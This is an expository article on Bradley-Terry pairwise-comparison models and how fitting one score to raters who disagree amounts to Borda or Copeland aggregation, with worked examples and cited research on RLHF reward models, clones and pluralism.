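# Whose preferences a pairwise-comparison model aggregates: Bradley-Terry models for raters who disagree

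## The Bradley-Terry model and its two readings

The Bradley-Terry (BT) model is a statistical formula that turns judgements of the form "this one is better than that one" into a score for each option. Statisticians first used it to rank chess players and foods. It is now also used in training AI chatbots, in public league tables of language models, and in some systems that choose which videos or articles people see. The people who supply the comparisons, called raters, may be paid annotators, users of a platform or members of the public. They may compare videos, a chatbot's answers or whole language models. The model combines all their judgements into one list of scores, so if the raters want different things, the list must favour some of them over others.

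People use marks out of ten differently, and one rater's 7 is another's 5. Goldberger and Rudi (2026) point out in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* that even a thumbs-up can mean different things to different evaluators, whereas "A is better than B" is hard to misread. Comparing is also quick. When Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on human judgements in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, contractors watched two clips of a second or two each and answered the average query in 3 to 5 seconds.

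*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formats. Fifteen experts, five for each of three genres, judged 150 Chinese paintings both ways. On Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that equals 1 when all rankings are identical, the comparisons scored 0.795 and the ratings 0.697. Each expert made far more comparisons than ratings, which could alone explain such a gap, but agreement was still higher for comparisons when the researchers equalised the number of judgements. The experts still disagreed a good deal in both formats.

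Comparisons are only relative, so a rater who compares two terrible essays still names a winner. The format can also change the judgment. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), a study of feedback on chatbot answers, reports that in 58% of 500 comparisons, marks given to two answers side by side were inconsistent with marks given to the same answers singly.

### From comparisons to scores

Give each option i a score s_i. The model then sets the probability that option i beats option j at

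P(i ≻ j) = σ(s_i − s_j), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The symbol ≻ means "beats", and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of winning. An option with a lead of 1 wins about 73% of the time, a lead of 2 about 88%, and a lead of 3 about 95%. A 60–40 split corresponds to a lead of about 0.41. Statisticians call a function that converts a difference in scores into a probability a link function.

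Maximum-likelihood fitting estimates the unobserved scores by finding those that make the recorded comparisons most probable. In practice, this means minimising the logistic loss, which is −log σ(s_winner − s_loser) for each comparison. The loss is 0.31 if the current scores gave the winner a 73% chance and 1.31 if they gave it 27%. Each comparison pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down in proportion to the probability the model gave the opposite result, so surprising results move the scores most. If every option has its own free score, these pushes balance when each option's expected number of wins equals its actual number. This condition follows from the likelihood equations in Bradley (1982), *Paired Comparisons*. It also connects the fitted scores to Borda scores, the average probability that an option beats one drawn at random from those compared.

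Only differences between scores affect the model's predictions. Adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 2 means nothing by itself, and analysts usually fix the total at zero. The size of a difference is also ambiguous. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) writes the probability as σ((r_i − r_j)/q), where r is an option's value and q is the amount of noise in the judgement. Doubling both the values and the noise leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a wide gap between scores may mean that one option is much better or that raters notice a small advantage very reliably.

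The comparisons must also connect the options. If raters never compare videos in one set with videos in another, the data can't determine the two sets' relative scores. An option that wins every comparison has an estimated score that grows without bound.

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a close relative of the Bradley-Terry (BT) model in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, using the normal curve in place of the logistic one. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo arrived at the BT formula in a paper on chess tournaments, which writers date to 1928 or 1929, and applied it to the New York tournament of 1924. The field then lay mostly dormant for about 25 years, as Glickman recounts in *Introductory note to 1928*. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered the formula in 1952, apparently without knowing of Zermelo's work. Bradley's interest came from taste tests. Hamilton, Tawn and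 Firth (2023) note in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* that the normal and logistic curves usually give very similar fitted models.

### Two readings of a 60–40 split

Suppose 1,000 people each compare answer A with answer B once, and 600 choose A. The model scores A 0.41 higher than B. Two quite different explanations could account for that gap.

Suppose 600 of 1,000 raters choose A over B. On one reading, all the raters share a single scale of value but judge it with some noise. A is slightly better, and any rater asked repeatedly would pick A about 60% of the time, so the 400 who chose B made an error. On the other reading, no one made an error, because 600 raters prefer A and 400 prefer B, and each would give the same answer if asked again.

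The Bradley-Terry formula is compatible with both readings. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives it from raters who each add a personal bias to an option's underlying value s and always pick the option with the higher total. If the difference between a rater's biases for options i and j follows a logistic distribution across the population, a randomly drawn rater picks option i with probability σ(s_i − s_j), which is the Bradley-Terry formula. The paper calls these personal terms biases, but they may simply be what each rater values.

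Asking each person the same question twice would help distinguish the two readings. If the 60/40 split were pure noise and the answers were independent, 48% of people would contradict themselves the second time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), but if it were pure disagreement, no one would. One answer per person isn't enough to distinguish the readings, and most large datasets have little more than that for any given pair.

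The choice of reading changes what a majority means. On the noise reading, raters are interchangeable, the majority is evidence about which answer is better, and adding raters brings the scores closer to the truth. On the disagreement reading, adding raters only measures the split more precisely, and choosing A still leaves 40% of people with the answer they did not want. It makes sense to ask whose preferences the scores follow only on the disagreement reading.

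Thurstone saw the problem at the start. His law first applied to one observer who judges the same pair many times and wavers. He extended it to a group whose members each judge a pair once, and called this safe provided the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices. A year later, in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, he asked 239 Chicago undergraduates which of two nationalities or races they would rather associate with, for all 210 pairs of 21 groups. One scale predicted the observed percentages to within 3 points on average. The worst match, 6 points, was for Jews. Some 15% of the students were Jewish and prejudice against Jews was common among the others, so Thurstone suspected that attitudes toward Jews had two peaks. He had deliberately left the group mixed despite his earlier proviso, and the model still fitted well, so a good fit is weak evidence that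 people share a scale.

Engineers have mostly used the noise reading. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, to allow for a constant rate of error. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) goes further and treats raters' misperceptions, their differing criteria and the different weights they give those criteria as noise around one hidden value. The noise reading has some merit, because raters do make mistakes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that they may reward a confident answer that is wrong, but adds that two reasonable annotators may also disagree. Real data presumably contain both mistakes and reasonable disagreement.

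In a small example from Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper, which Bradley retells, two judges tasted pork roasts from pigs raised on three diets. Each judge compared every pair of diets five times, which is enough repetition to show disagreement. The table gives the number of wins, with the fitted BT score in brackets.

| Diet | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Both pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (−1.47) | 7 (+0.58) | 8 (−0.27) |
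| 2 | 7 (+0.73) | 5 (0.00) | 12 (+0.27) |
| 3 | 7 (+0.73) | 3 (−0.58) | 10 (0.00) |

When their results are pooled, the judges seem almost indifferent between the diets. If the diets were equally good, chance would produce differences this large more than half the time. But a gap this wide between the two judges would arise by chance only about once in 70 trials (a rough figure, with 30 tastings in all). Bradley attributes the apparent indifference to their disagreement. The pooled scores are also closer to Judge 1's view of diet 1. It finishes last, even though it is Judge 2's favourite, because Judge 1 rejected it more consistently than Judge 2 chose it.

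### What the scores are for

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses comparisons to train chatbots. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe the standard procedure in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Their team at OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for a language model to imitate and then ranked the model's own answers. The team used those rankings to fit a reward model, a learned function that scores any answer to any prompt, and then trained the language model to earn high scores from it. The function is needed because a given answer usually appears in only one comparison, as Sun and colleagues observe, which is too few to estimate a separate score for it. Ouyang and colleagues say that the procedure aligns the model to "a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and researchers. Direct preference optimisation,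 a popular shortcut, drops the separate reward model. It expresses the reward through the language model's own probabilities and, as *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) sets out, substitutes that expression into the BT formula.

The training step can magnify a narrow majority. The usual method rewards high scores but penalises drift from the starting model. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), the ideal result of this method is that each answer's new probability is proportional to its old one times e^(β × score), where a larger β means that training favours high scores more strongly. If two answers start out equally likely and raters split 60–40 between them, a β of 10 (chosen here for illustration) makes the majority's answer about 58 times as likely as the other, so the chatbot rarely gives the answer that 40% of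 raters preferred.

A recommendation platform collects users' comparisons of videos, articles or products, fits a score to each item and lists the highest-scoring items first. Unlike the operator of a single chatbot trained on a single reward, the platform can fit separate scores for each user and show everyone a different list, in which case disagreement matters little. But if everyone gets the same list, or one person's comparisons help to fill in another's scores, suiting one user's tastes can again make the list worse for another.

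### Terms from social choice

In social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, an aggregation rule is any procedure that turns many people's preferences into one ranking, choice or mixture of choices. Majority voting is an aggregation rule, and so is fitting a single set of BT scores to everybody's comparisons, even if the people doing the fitting think of it as measurement.

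A Condorcet winner is an option that a majority prefers to each of the others in pairwise comparisons. There may not be one. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This is a majority cycle, and it arises even though every rater is consistent. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that no set of scores can reproduce cyclic preferences. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the BT fit gives A, B and C the same score and predicts a 50–50 split for every pair.

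Average utility, or utilitarian welfare, is the mean over the population of how much each person values an option. The option with the higher average utility may not be the one most people prefer. If 60% of people prefer A to B by 1 unit and 40% prefer B to A by 3 units, A wins a majority vote, but B's average utility is 0.6 units higher. Comparisons record which option each person chose, but not how strongly they preferred it.

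Extensions of the BT model can change the answer format, the treatment of raters, the scores or the way raters' preferences are combined. Raters can report ties or degrees of preference instead of only choosing one option. The formula can depend on who is answering. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) gives each type of person a separate reward function, and Fang and colleagues describe mixtures in which several hidden groups each have their own scores. Scores can also depend on features of the option, or on the prompt a chatbot was answering. The standard model combines raters' preferences as part of the fit, but an extension can estimate each person's scores first and then merge them with an openly chosen rule.

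## How one fitted score combines raters who disagree

The eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda proposed an election rule in which each voter ranks all the candidates, and each candidate earns a point for every rival that the voter ranks lower. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to many people's comparisons ranks the options in the same order as Borda's rule, provided that the model fits a separate score for each option and the pairs to compare are chosen at random.

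### Why the fitted order is Borda's order

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. They assume unlimited data, so that the comparisons reveal exactly what share of raters, p_ij, prefer option i to option j. Chance picks the two options for each comparison independently, and option i comes up with probability w_i. The average logistic loss is then

L = −Σ_i Σ_j w_i w_j p_ij log σ(s_i − s_j).

At the best scores, a tiny change in any one score leaves the loss unchanged, so every derivative is zero. The derivative with respect to option i's score is

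∂L/∂s_i = w_i Σ_j w_j [σ(s_i − s_j) − p_ij],

and setting it to zero gives

Σ_j w_j p_ij = Σ_j w_j σ(s_i − s_j).

The left-hand side is option i's Borda score and the right-hand side is the win rate the model predicts for it, so the equation is the balance between actual and expected wins described earlier.

It remains to show that a higher Borda score means a higher fitted score. Let f(t) = Σ_j w_j σ(t − s_j), which is the predicted win rate of an imaginary option with score t against the same field. The last equation then reads Borda(i) = f(s_i), with the same f for every option. Each term of f rises as t rises, so f is strictly increasing, and one option has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. (The sums include the case in which an option meets itself, which counts as half a win on both sides. Without it, each option would face a slightly different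 field and need its own f.)

Halpern and colleagues trace the equality of real and predicted win rates to Zermelo's chess paper, Bradley and Terry, and later papers by Lester Ford, Henry Daniels and Thomas Jech, all of whom assumed that a BT model had generated the results. Lowell Anderson and colleagues stated the theorem in nearly its present form in 2009. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, restated it for RLHF, where that assumption is hard to believe because raters want different things. They added a small penalty on large scores, (λ/2) Σ s_i², to keep the score of an unbeaten option finite, and proved that the fitted scores still rank the options in Borda order.

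### A majority's favourite in second place

Suppose 55% of raters rank three answers A ≻ B ≻ C and the other 45% rank them B ≻ C ≻ A. Answer A is the first choice of a majority and also the Condorcet winner, since 55% prefer it to each of the other two.

If raters compare all three pairs equally often, A's win rates against its two opponents add up to 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10. B's add up to 0.45 + 1.00 = 1.45, because everybody prefers B to C, and C's to 0.45. The BT model therefore puts B first. The fitted scores are about 0.53 for B, 0 for A and −0.99 for C, and they imply these predictions:

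| Comparison | Share who prefer the first | BT prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 37% |
| A against C | 55% | 73% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The model predicts that B beats A 63% of the time, but 55% of people prefer A. A's predicted win rates against B and C still add up to 1.10, as the theorem requires, because the model overrates A against C by as much as it underrates A against B. With three options, the two errors for each option must cancel in this way, so all three predictions are off by the same amount, 18 points.

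A needs more than a bare majority to finish first. If a share p of raters rank A ≻ B ≻ C and the rest rank B ≻ C ≻ A, A's win rates sum to 2p and B's to 2 − p, so A comes first only when p is above two thirds. If a chatbot starts out equally likely to answer with A or B, training it on the scores above with the β of 10 from the earlier illustration makes it about 200 times as likely to answer with B as with A.

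### When pooled preferences fit the model

More data would not shrink the 18-point errors, because no set of scores reproduces these shares. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) give the exact condition for a perfect fit. Each option i must have a positive number h_i such that, for every pair, the odds of i beating j equal h_i / h_j. The scores are then the logarithms of these numbers. With three options, the odds of A over B multiplied by the odds of B over C must equal the odds of A over C.

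The condition applies to the pooled shares, which may or may not meet it when raters disagree. Suppose half the raters follow a BT model with scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, and the other half follow one with the scores reversed. Every pair splits 50–50, so a BT model with three equal scores fits perfectly even though the two halves have opposite preferences. Now suppose half the raters have scores of 4, 2 and 0 and the rest toss a coin every time, which is equivalent to a BT model with equal scores. The pool prefers A to B 69% of the time and B to C 69% of the time. A BT model that matched both figures would predict 83% for A over C, but the true share is 74%, so no BT model fits the pool exactly.

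Pukdee and colleagues also explain that shares fit a BT model exactly when they could have come from a process that draws the preferred options from one distribution and, independently, the rejected options from another. Independence fails if, for example, someone makes the preferred answers by editing the rejected ones, since each preferred answer then resembles the one it was edited from.

When no BT model fits the shares exactly, minimising the logistic loss finds the one closest to them in Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse one set of probabilities predicts outcomes than the set that generated them. Pairs that raters compare more often get more weight. In a simulation by Pukdee and colleagues, as the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the data came from a BT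 model, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 when they did not. The fitted scores approached the same target in both cases.

### Is putting B first a fault?

If a platform used the model fitted to the 55–45 population to predict whether a visitor would pick A or B, its predictions would be wrong more often than right.

There is a decent case for B as the collective choice. Choosing A gives 55% of people their favourite and 45% their last choice, while choosing B gives 45% their favourite and the other 55% their second choice. If each person values their three options at 2, 1 and 0, average utility is 1.10 for A and 1.45 for B. These averages equal the summed win rates because, with these values, each Borda point is worth one unit of utility to the person who awards it.

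Halpern and colleagues describe Borda's rule as favouring broad acceptability over deep support. It tends to pick an option that no group strongly objects to and to mark down options that divide people. Critics have long complained that this rewards bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. For a chatbot, that could mean hedged, inoffensive answers even when most users would prefer direct ones.

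Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which the compromise is much harder to defend. Option a has utility 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest. Option b has utility 3 for 90% of people and 1 for the rest, and option c has utility 2 for everyone. The average utilities are 6, 2.8 and 2. Majorities prefer the same order in every pair: 60% prefer a to b, 60% prefer a to c, and 90% prefer b to c. Yet b's Borda score is 0.60 and a's is 0.57, so a BT model ranks b first, contrary to both majority preference and average utility.

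One defence of Borda's rule is that pooled comparisons leave few alternatives. Many election rules award fixed points for each place in a voter's ranking, such as one point for first place and none for the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda's is the only such rule that can be applied using just the share of voters who prefer each option to each other option. They compare two small electorates. In one, the two voters rank b ≻ a ≻ c and c ≻ a ≻ b; in the other, they rank a ≻ b ≻ c and c ≻ b ≻ a. Every pair splits evenly in both, so the shares are identical, but a is nobody's first choice in the first electorate and one voter's first choice in the second. However, rules that use only pairwise majorities remain available, and voters can sometimes gain under Borda's rule by misreporting their preferences.

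So B's first place is reasonable if the options are fairly evenly spaced in how much people like them, and hard to justify if the majority cares intensely about A. Comparisons do not record which is true, and a developer who keeps only the fitted scores will not know that 55% of people prefer A.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a comparison but is missing from the fitted model's input. They write an option's value as u(a, z), where a is the option and z is the hidden context. The share who prefer a to b is then the probability, over random draws of z, that u(a, z) exceeds u(b, z), with ties counting half. The context z might be the rater's identity, their instructions, or the day of the week. It might also be a momentary error of judgement, in which case the formula can reduce to Thurstone's model. Both readings of a 60–40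 split therefore fit this framework, and the Borda theorem holds under either.

In their main example, which is hypothetical, a company builds a chatbot to help American school students apply to college and asks its customers which content they find helpful. Some of it concerns the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for students from low-income families. Most of the customers are well off and would rather read something else, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less often. The majority gain slightly, and the poorer students lose information that might have decided whether they could afford college. The researchers suppose at one point that 80% of the customers are well off. In that case, mentioning the grant raises average utility if a poorer student gains more than four times what a richer one loses, but the comparisons split 80–20 however large that gain is.

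Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the BT order matches the order by average utility if people's deviations from the average have the same distribution for every option and are independent from one option to the next. A person's deviation is their value for an option minus the option's average value. The proof also needs a mild condition to rule out cases in which slightly raising an option's average would not win it any more comparisons. The result holds because, under these conditions, an option a with a higher average than b beats any third option at least as often as b does, and beats b more than half the time.

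People with coherent tastes will often break these conditions. The grant matters a lot to some students and hardly at all to others, while their opinions of a page on essay technique may barely differ, so the deviations are not alike. Independence fails whenever people who like one option also tend to like another, as presumably happens with answers to political questions. The theorem suits a population with small idiosyncratic differences between raters much better than one made up of distinct groups.

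A second result explains what goes wrong in the grant example. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an option's Borda score equals the average, over people, of the option's percentile rank among all the options by that person's own values:

Borda(a) = E_z[F_z(u(a, z))],

where F_z is the cumulative distribution of person z's values across the options. Average utility is the same expression without F_z. In the example with options a, b and c, a member of the 60% values them at 10, 3 and 2, and the percentile ranks are 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6. The 7-unit gap between a and b has shrunk to the same size as the 1-unit gap between b and c. No one can push an option's percentile above 1 or below 0, so a student whose whole future depends on the grant has no more influence than one who is mildly curious about it.

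If a person's values follow a bell curve, F_z is S-shaped and flattens at both ends, so Borda's rule gives extreme likes and dislikes less weight than average utility does. Siththaranjan and colleagues do not treat this as purely a defect, because they think catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

### Scores with a spread

Their proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, replaces each option's single score with a distribution of values. One version learns a mean μ and a standard deviation τ for each option and predicts that a beats b with probability Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(τ_a² + τ_b²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The other, categorical version spreads probability over ten evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. Training maximises the likelihood of the comparisons, as before. The spread is meant to capture hidden context rather than a shortage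 of data, so it should persist however many comparisons raters supply.

The categorical version can reproduce the 55–45 population exactly by giving A the value 1 with probability 0.55 and the value 0 with probability 0.45, and placing B just above C somewhere between those values. A's wide spread correctly shows that people are split over it. But the same predictions are compatible with different orders of the means. A's mean is 0.55, which is the lowest of the three if B and C are at 8/9 and 7/9, and the highest if they are at 2/9 and 1/9. The method also treats the values of two options as independent draws, so it can represent that A divides people but not whether those who dislike A are the same people who like B.

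To summarise a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues compute r², the fraction of the total variation in value that the options themselves account for:

r² = Var(μ) / (Var(μ) + average of τ²).

A value near 1 means that hidden context matters little. They tried this on HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. The two kinds of label came with such different prompts that a model could tell from the prompt which standard applied. To hide the standard, the researchers had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. Its labels agreed with the human ones 63% of the time when both used the same standard. The r² values were:

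| Labels used for training | Mean and spread | Categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Combining the two standards lowered r² in both versions, so the method detected a conflict that was not identified in its input. But the categorical version gave 0.53 for harmlessness labels alone, and the other version gave the same value for the combined data. An r² value is therefore hard to interpret unless it is compared with another from the same version.

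The researchers also tested the reward models on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model trained on helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4% of pairs. One trained on harmlessness labels did so in only 3.7%, but it was no better than chance at identifying helpful answers to ordinary prompts. An ordinary model trained on both sets of labels scored the harmful answer higher in 25.1% of pairs. Distributional models did slightly worse when answers were ranked by the means of their distributions, at 30.5% and 32.1%. Ranking each answer by the bottom 1% of its distribution instead cut those rates to 20.3% and 13.4%, with little or no loss of helpfulness.

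Ranking by the bottom of the distribution in effect lets a low score under any one standard veto an option. This is sensible for instructions on committing a crime, but among people with different tastes it lets whoever likes an option least decide. In the 55–45 population, it would rank A last, below C, although a majority prefers A to C.

These experiments date from 2023 and used Llama-2-7B, a small open model now far out of date. Halpern and colleagues describe several later approaches that keep more of the structure of disagreement than a spread can. Researchers have fitted a separate reward function to each group of raters, or estimated a few numbers for each user that adjust a shared model. A 2025 method by four researchers, including Halpern, needs no predefined groups. It fits a small set of reward functions whose combined choices match the observed shares. Two reward functions, one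 for each ranking and weighted 55 to 45, would describe the population above completely.

### Majority labels and Copeland's rule

Some developers collect several votes on each pair and keep only the majority's verdict. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects do this deliberately and treat the disagreement as noise. Every p_ij in the relabelled data is 1 or 0, so an option's Borda score is the fraction of opponents it beats by a majority. Ranking by Borda score then becomes Copeland's rule, which ranks options by their number of majority wins. Arthur Copeland proposed it in 1951.

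In the 55–45 population, A has two majority wins, B has one and C has none, so relabelling moves A from second place to first. The 45% who rank A last no longer affect its rank. Because A now wins every comparison, the fit needs the penalty on large scores.

Copeland's rule always puts a Condorcet winner first, but it ignores the size of majorities. Suppose X beats each of ten rivals by 51 to 49, and one of those rivals, Y, beats the other nine unanimously. Copeland's rule puts X first, with ten wins to Y's nine, while Borda's rule puts Y first, with a score of 0.95 to X's 0.51.

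Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, use the link with Copeland's rule to defend ordinary RLHF and explain why it works so well in practice even though its reward model can rank a Condorcet winner second. They say that usually only one person judges each pair of answers, because a second opinion would double the cost of labelling. If exactly one rater judges every pair, each p_ij is already 1 or 0, and the ordinary fit coincides with Copeland's rule. Xiao and colleagues prove that the fit then puts any Condorcet winner first and reproduces the majority ranking whenever the majorities form a consistent ranking.

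The "majority" on each pair is then a single person. Suppose a different randomly chosen rater from the 55–45 population judges each of the three pairs. A wins both its comparisons 30% of the time, and B wins both of its comparisons 45% of the time. In the remaining 25% of cases, the labels form a cycle and all three options tie. The fit follows the labels every time, yet A, which most people prefer, ranks first less often than B. If one rater judges all three pairs, as when Ouyang and colleagues had a contractor rank all the answers to a prompt, A ranks first 55% of the time, and the fitted ranking is that rater's own.

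A real reward model also learns from thousands of prompts at once. If many prompts pose nearly the same choice to different raters, a model that treats those prompts alike has to fit the split between the raters, and its scores presumably follow something close to Borda's rule again.

Xiao and colleagues are cautious about this defence, calling the good behaviour "largely incidental", a by-product of tight budgets. They recommend majority labels for developers who can afford several raters per pair. They prove that, when every rater ranks all the options, a fit to majority labels puts any majority favourite first and never ranks an option below one that everybody likes less. Neither guarantee holds with one rater per pair. For instance, if the recorded votes form a cycle, A and B can get equal scores even though the only vote between them favours A.

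Their theorem may not be needed to explain why RLHF works. Halpern and colleagues observe that its successes have come on tasks where raters largely agree, and on those tasks Borda's rule and Copeland's would usually pick the same answer.

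## How the choice of options and the form of the reward function change the result

An option's Borda score depends on its opponents. In the 55–45 population, where 55% of raters rank A ≻ B ≻ C and 45% rank B ≻ C ≻ A, the BT model ranks B first when raters compare every pair equally often. If C appears rarely enough, the model ranks A first, even though the raters' preferences are the same.

### How often each option appears

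Suppose chance draws the options with frequencies d_A, d_B and d_C, which add up to 1, and an option drawn against itself counts as a tie. Then

Borda(A) = 0.50 d_A + 0.55 d_B + 0.55 d_C

Borda(B) = 0.45 d_A + 0.50 d_B + 1.00 d_C

Since d_A + d_B = 1 − d_C, B's lead over A is 0.5 d_C − 0.05. B therefore overtakes A once C makes up more than one tenth of the draws, regardless of how the rest are split between A and B. This happens because C beats A 45% of the time and never beats B. Someone who wanted B to win could add more answers like C, which nobody ranks first and everybody ranks below B.

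In RLHF, a language model usually writes the answers that raters compare, so how often an answer appears depends on how often the model produces it. If both answers come from the chatbot being trained, other answers are mostly compared with the ones it already gives often. The developer also changes these frequencies by choosing which models to sample and which answers to discard.

One common filter is best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and pairs the best of them with a rejected one. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, show that the scores a BT model learns from such pairs depend on N and on the distribution the answers came from. In the versions for which they derive formulas, the scores still rank the answers in the same order as an underlying reward. This is reassuring if there is one reward to recover, but if raters disagree,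 whoever picks the "best" of the N has already favored some raters' preferences over others'.

Some answers may never appear at all. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday chatbot prompts and chose among four answers, three of which the researchers had selected to express different values. One contrast was between secular and traditional values, and another was between self-expression and "survival" values, meaning economic and physical security. People in every country varied widely. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models, whose answers in English fell almost entirely on the secular and self-expression side and matched only 41% of people's preferences. On average, a set of four answers from one model included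 a traditional one 15% of the time and a survival one 30% of the time. (A language model classified the answers, and its accuracy on labelled examples was 80–91%.)

A rater who wants a traditional answer but sees four secular ones can only pick the least bad. Zhang and colleagues found that four common methods worked poorly for teaching a model any of these value positions from ordinary samples, even when the samples came from 21 models. All four worked much better when a single model wrote each set of answers and was told to represent diverse values. That instruction raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60% and the share with a survival answer to 53%.

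Asking a generator for diverse answers solves the problem of missing answers, but it also sets how often each position appears. Those frequencies, which the raters don't choose, determine how much each opponent counts in the ranking. A position gets roughly the same share of the answers whether half the population holds it or one person in fifty does. In the 55–45 population, A ranks first when the generator produces C in 5% of draws, but B ranks first when an instruction raises C to a third of draws.

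### Near-duplicate answers

A language model tends to give the same few answers in many wordings. Suppose it produces 21 answers to a prompt, 19 of them versions of A or B and two of them versions of C. C's share is 2/21, just under a tenth, so A comes first. One more paraphrase of C raises its share to 3/22, which is over a tenth, so B comes first.

Voting theorists call such copies clones and have long known that Borda's rule is sensitive to them. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) adapt the idea to RLHF. They represent each answer as a point in space, for instance with an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text so that similar texts lie close together. A method is robust to approximate clones if, for any set of answers and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that adding a new answer within ε of an existing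 one changes no existing score by more than δ. The new answer's score must also be within δ of its neighbour's. The definition assumes enough data for the recorded shares to equal the population's, because with less data a near-copy could supply useful extra comparisons.

The BT model fails this test even for an exact copy. In the proof, 40% of raters favour the order a, b, c, another 30% favour c, a, b, and the remaining 30% favour b, c, a, all with some noise. Counting a tie with itself as a half, a's win rates add up to 1.59 and b's to 1.50, so a comes first. When a copy of c is added, a beats it 45% of the time and b beats it 64% of the time. This raises a's total to 2.04 and b's to 2.14, so b comes first. A developer can merge exact copies before fitting, but if they merge everything within some fixed distance, pairs just outside that distance still cause the problem.

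Procaccia and colleagues instead give each answer a weight w_i. They take the whole space of possible answers and set w_i to the fraction of it that lies closer to answer i than to any other answer in the sample. The weighted loss is

L = −Σ_i Σ_j w_i w_j p_ij log σ(s_i − s_j) + (λ/2) Σ_i w_i s_i².

Apart from the penalty on large scores, this loss differs from the one in the Borda proof only in using an option's share of space instead of how often the option is drawn at random.

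They illustrate the weights with a square whose sides have length 1. Answers at three of its corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. A fourth answer, at (0.9, 1), is a near-copy of the one at (1, 1). It takes most of the area that was closest to the original, so the original's weight falls to 0.025 and the copy gets 0.395. Their combined weight is 0.42, slightly more than the original's 0.375, and the other two weights fall only slightly. As the copy moves closer to the original, the combined weight approaches 0.375. Adding a near-copy therefore barely changes the scores, provided that each rater's values also change only gradually from one point to the next.

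Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on text by having GPT-4o mini write descriptions of Paris that focused on romance, art or food. They also used the model to simulate three types of rater, in the same 40/30/30 proportions and with the same cycle of tastes as in the proof. A standard reward model trained on 1,000 comparisons scored romance highest. When the researchers added descriptions focused on restaurants, which are similar to the food descriptions, art scored highest instead. The weighted version gave each topic roughly the same score in both cases. The researchers say this demonstration does not show how common clones are in real data.

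Weighting stops the number of paraphrases from affecting the result, but the choice of space still affects it. The weighted fit ranks options by their average win rate with the w_i as frequencies, so in the 55–45 population B comes first exactly when C's region fills more than a tenth of the space. A different embedding, measure of distance or boundary can change the share that C's region fills, and therefore the ranking. Halpern and colleagues describe this as shifting the work from detecting duplicates to deciding which answers count as close. That decision is substantive because an embedding that places answers close together when they share most of their words may treat "take the medicine" and "do not take the medicine" as near-copies, although raters would value them very differently. An eccentric answer also gets a large weight because it is far from all the others.

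*Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) sets out general requirements for how similar items should share weight, and constructs other weighting schemes that meet them in Euclidean space. The same problem arises when near-identical tasks dominate an AI benchmark. These schemes also need someone to supply the distances between items.

### When all answers share the same parameters

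So far, every option has had its own free score. With free scores, the BT model ranks one option above another if every rater prefers it. This is the most basic guarantee of the Borda theorem, and social choice theorists call it unanimity or Pareto optimality. A real reward model computes all its scores from shared parameters so that it can score answers no rater has seen. Changing a parameter to fit one comparison then changes the scores of other answers too, which can violate unanimity.

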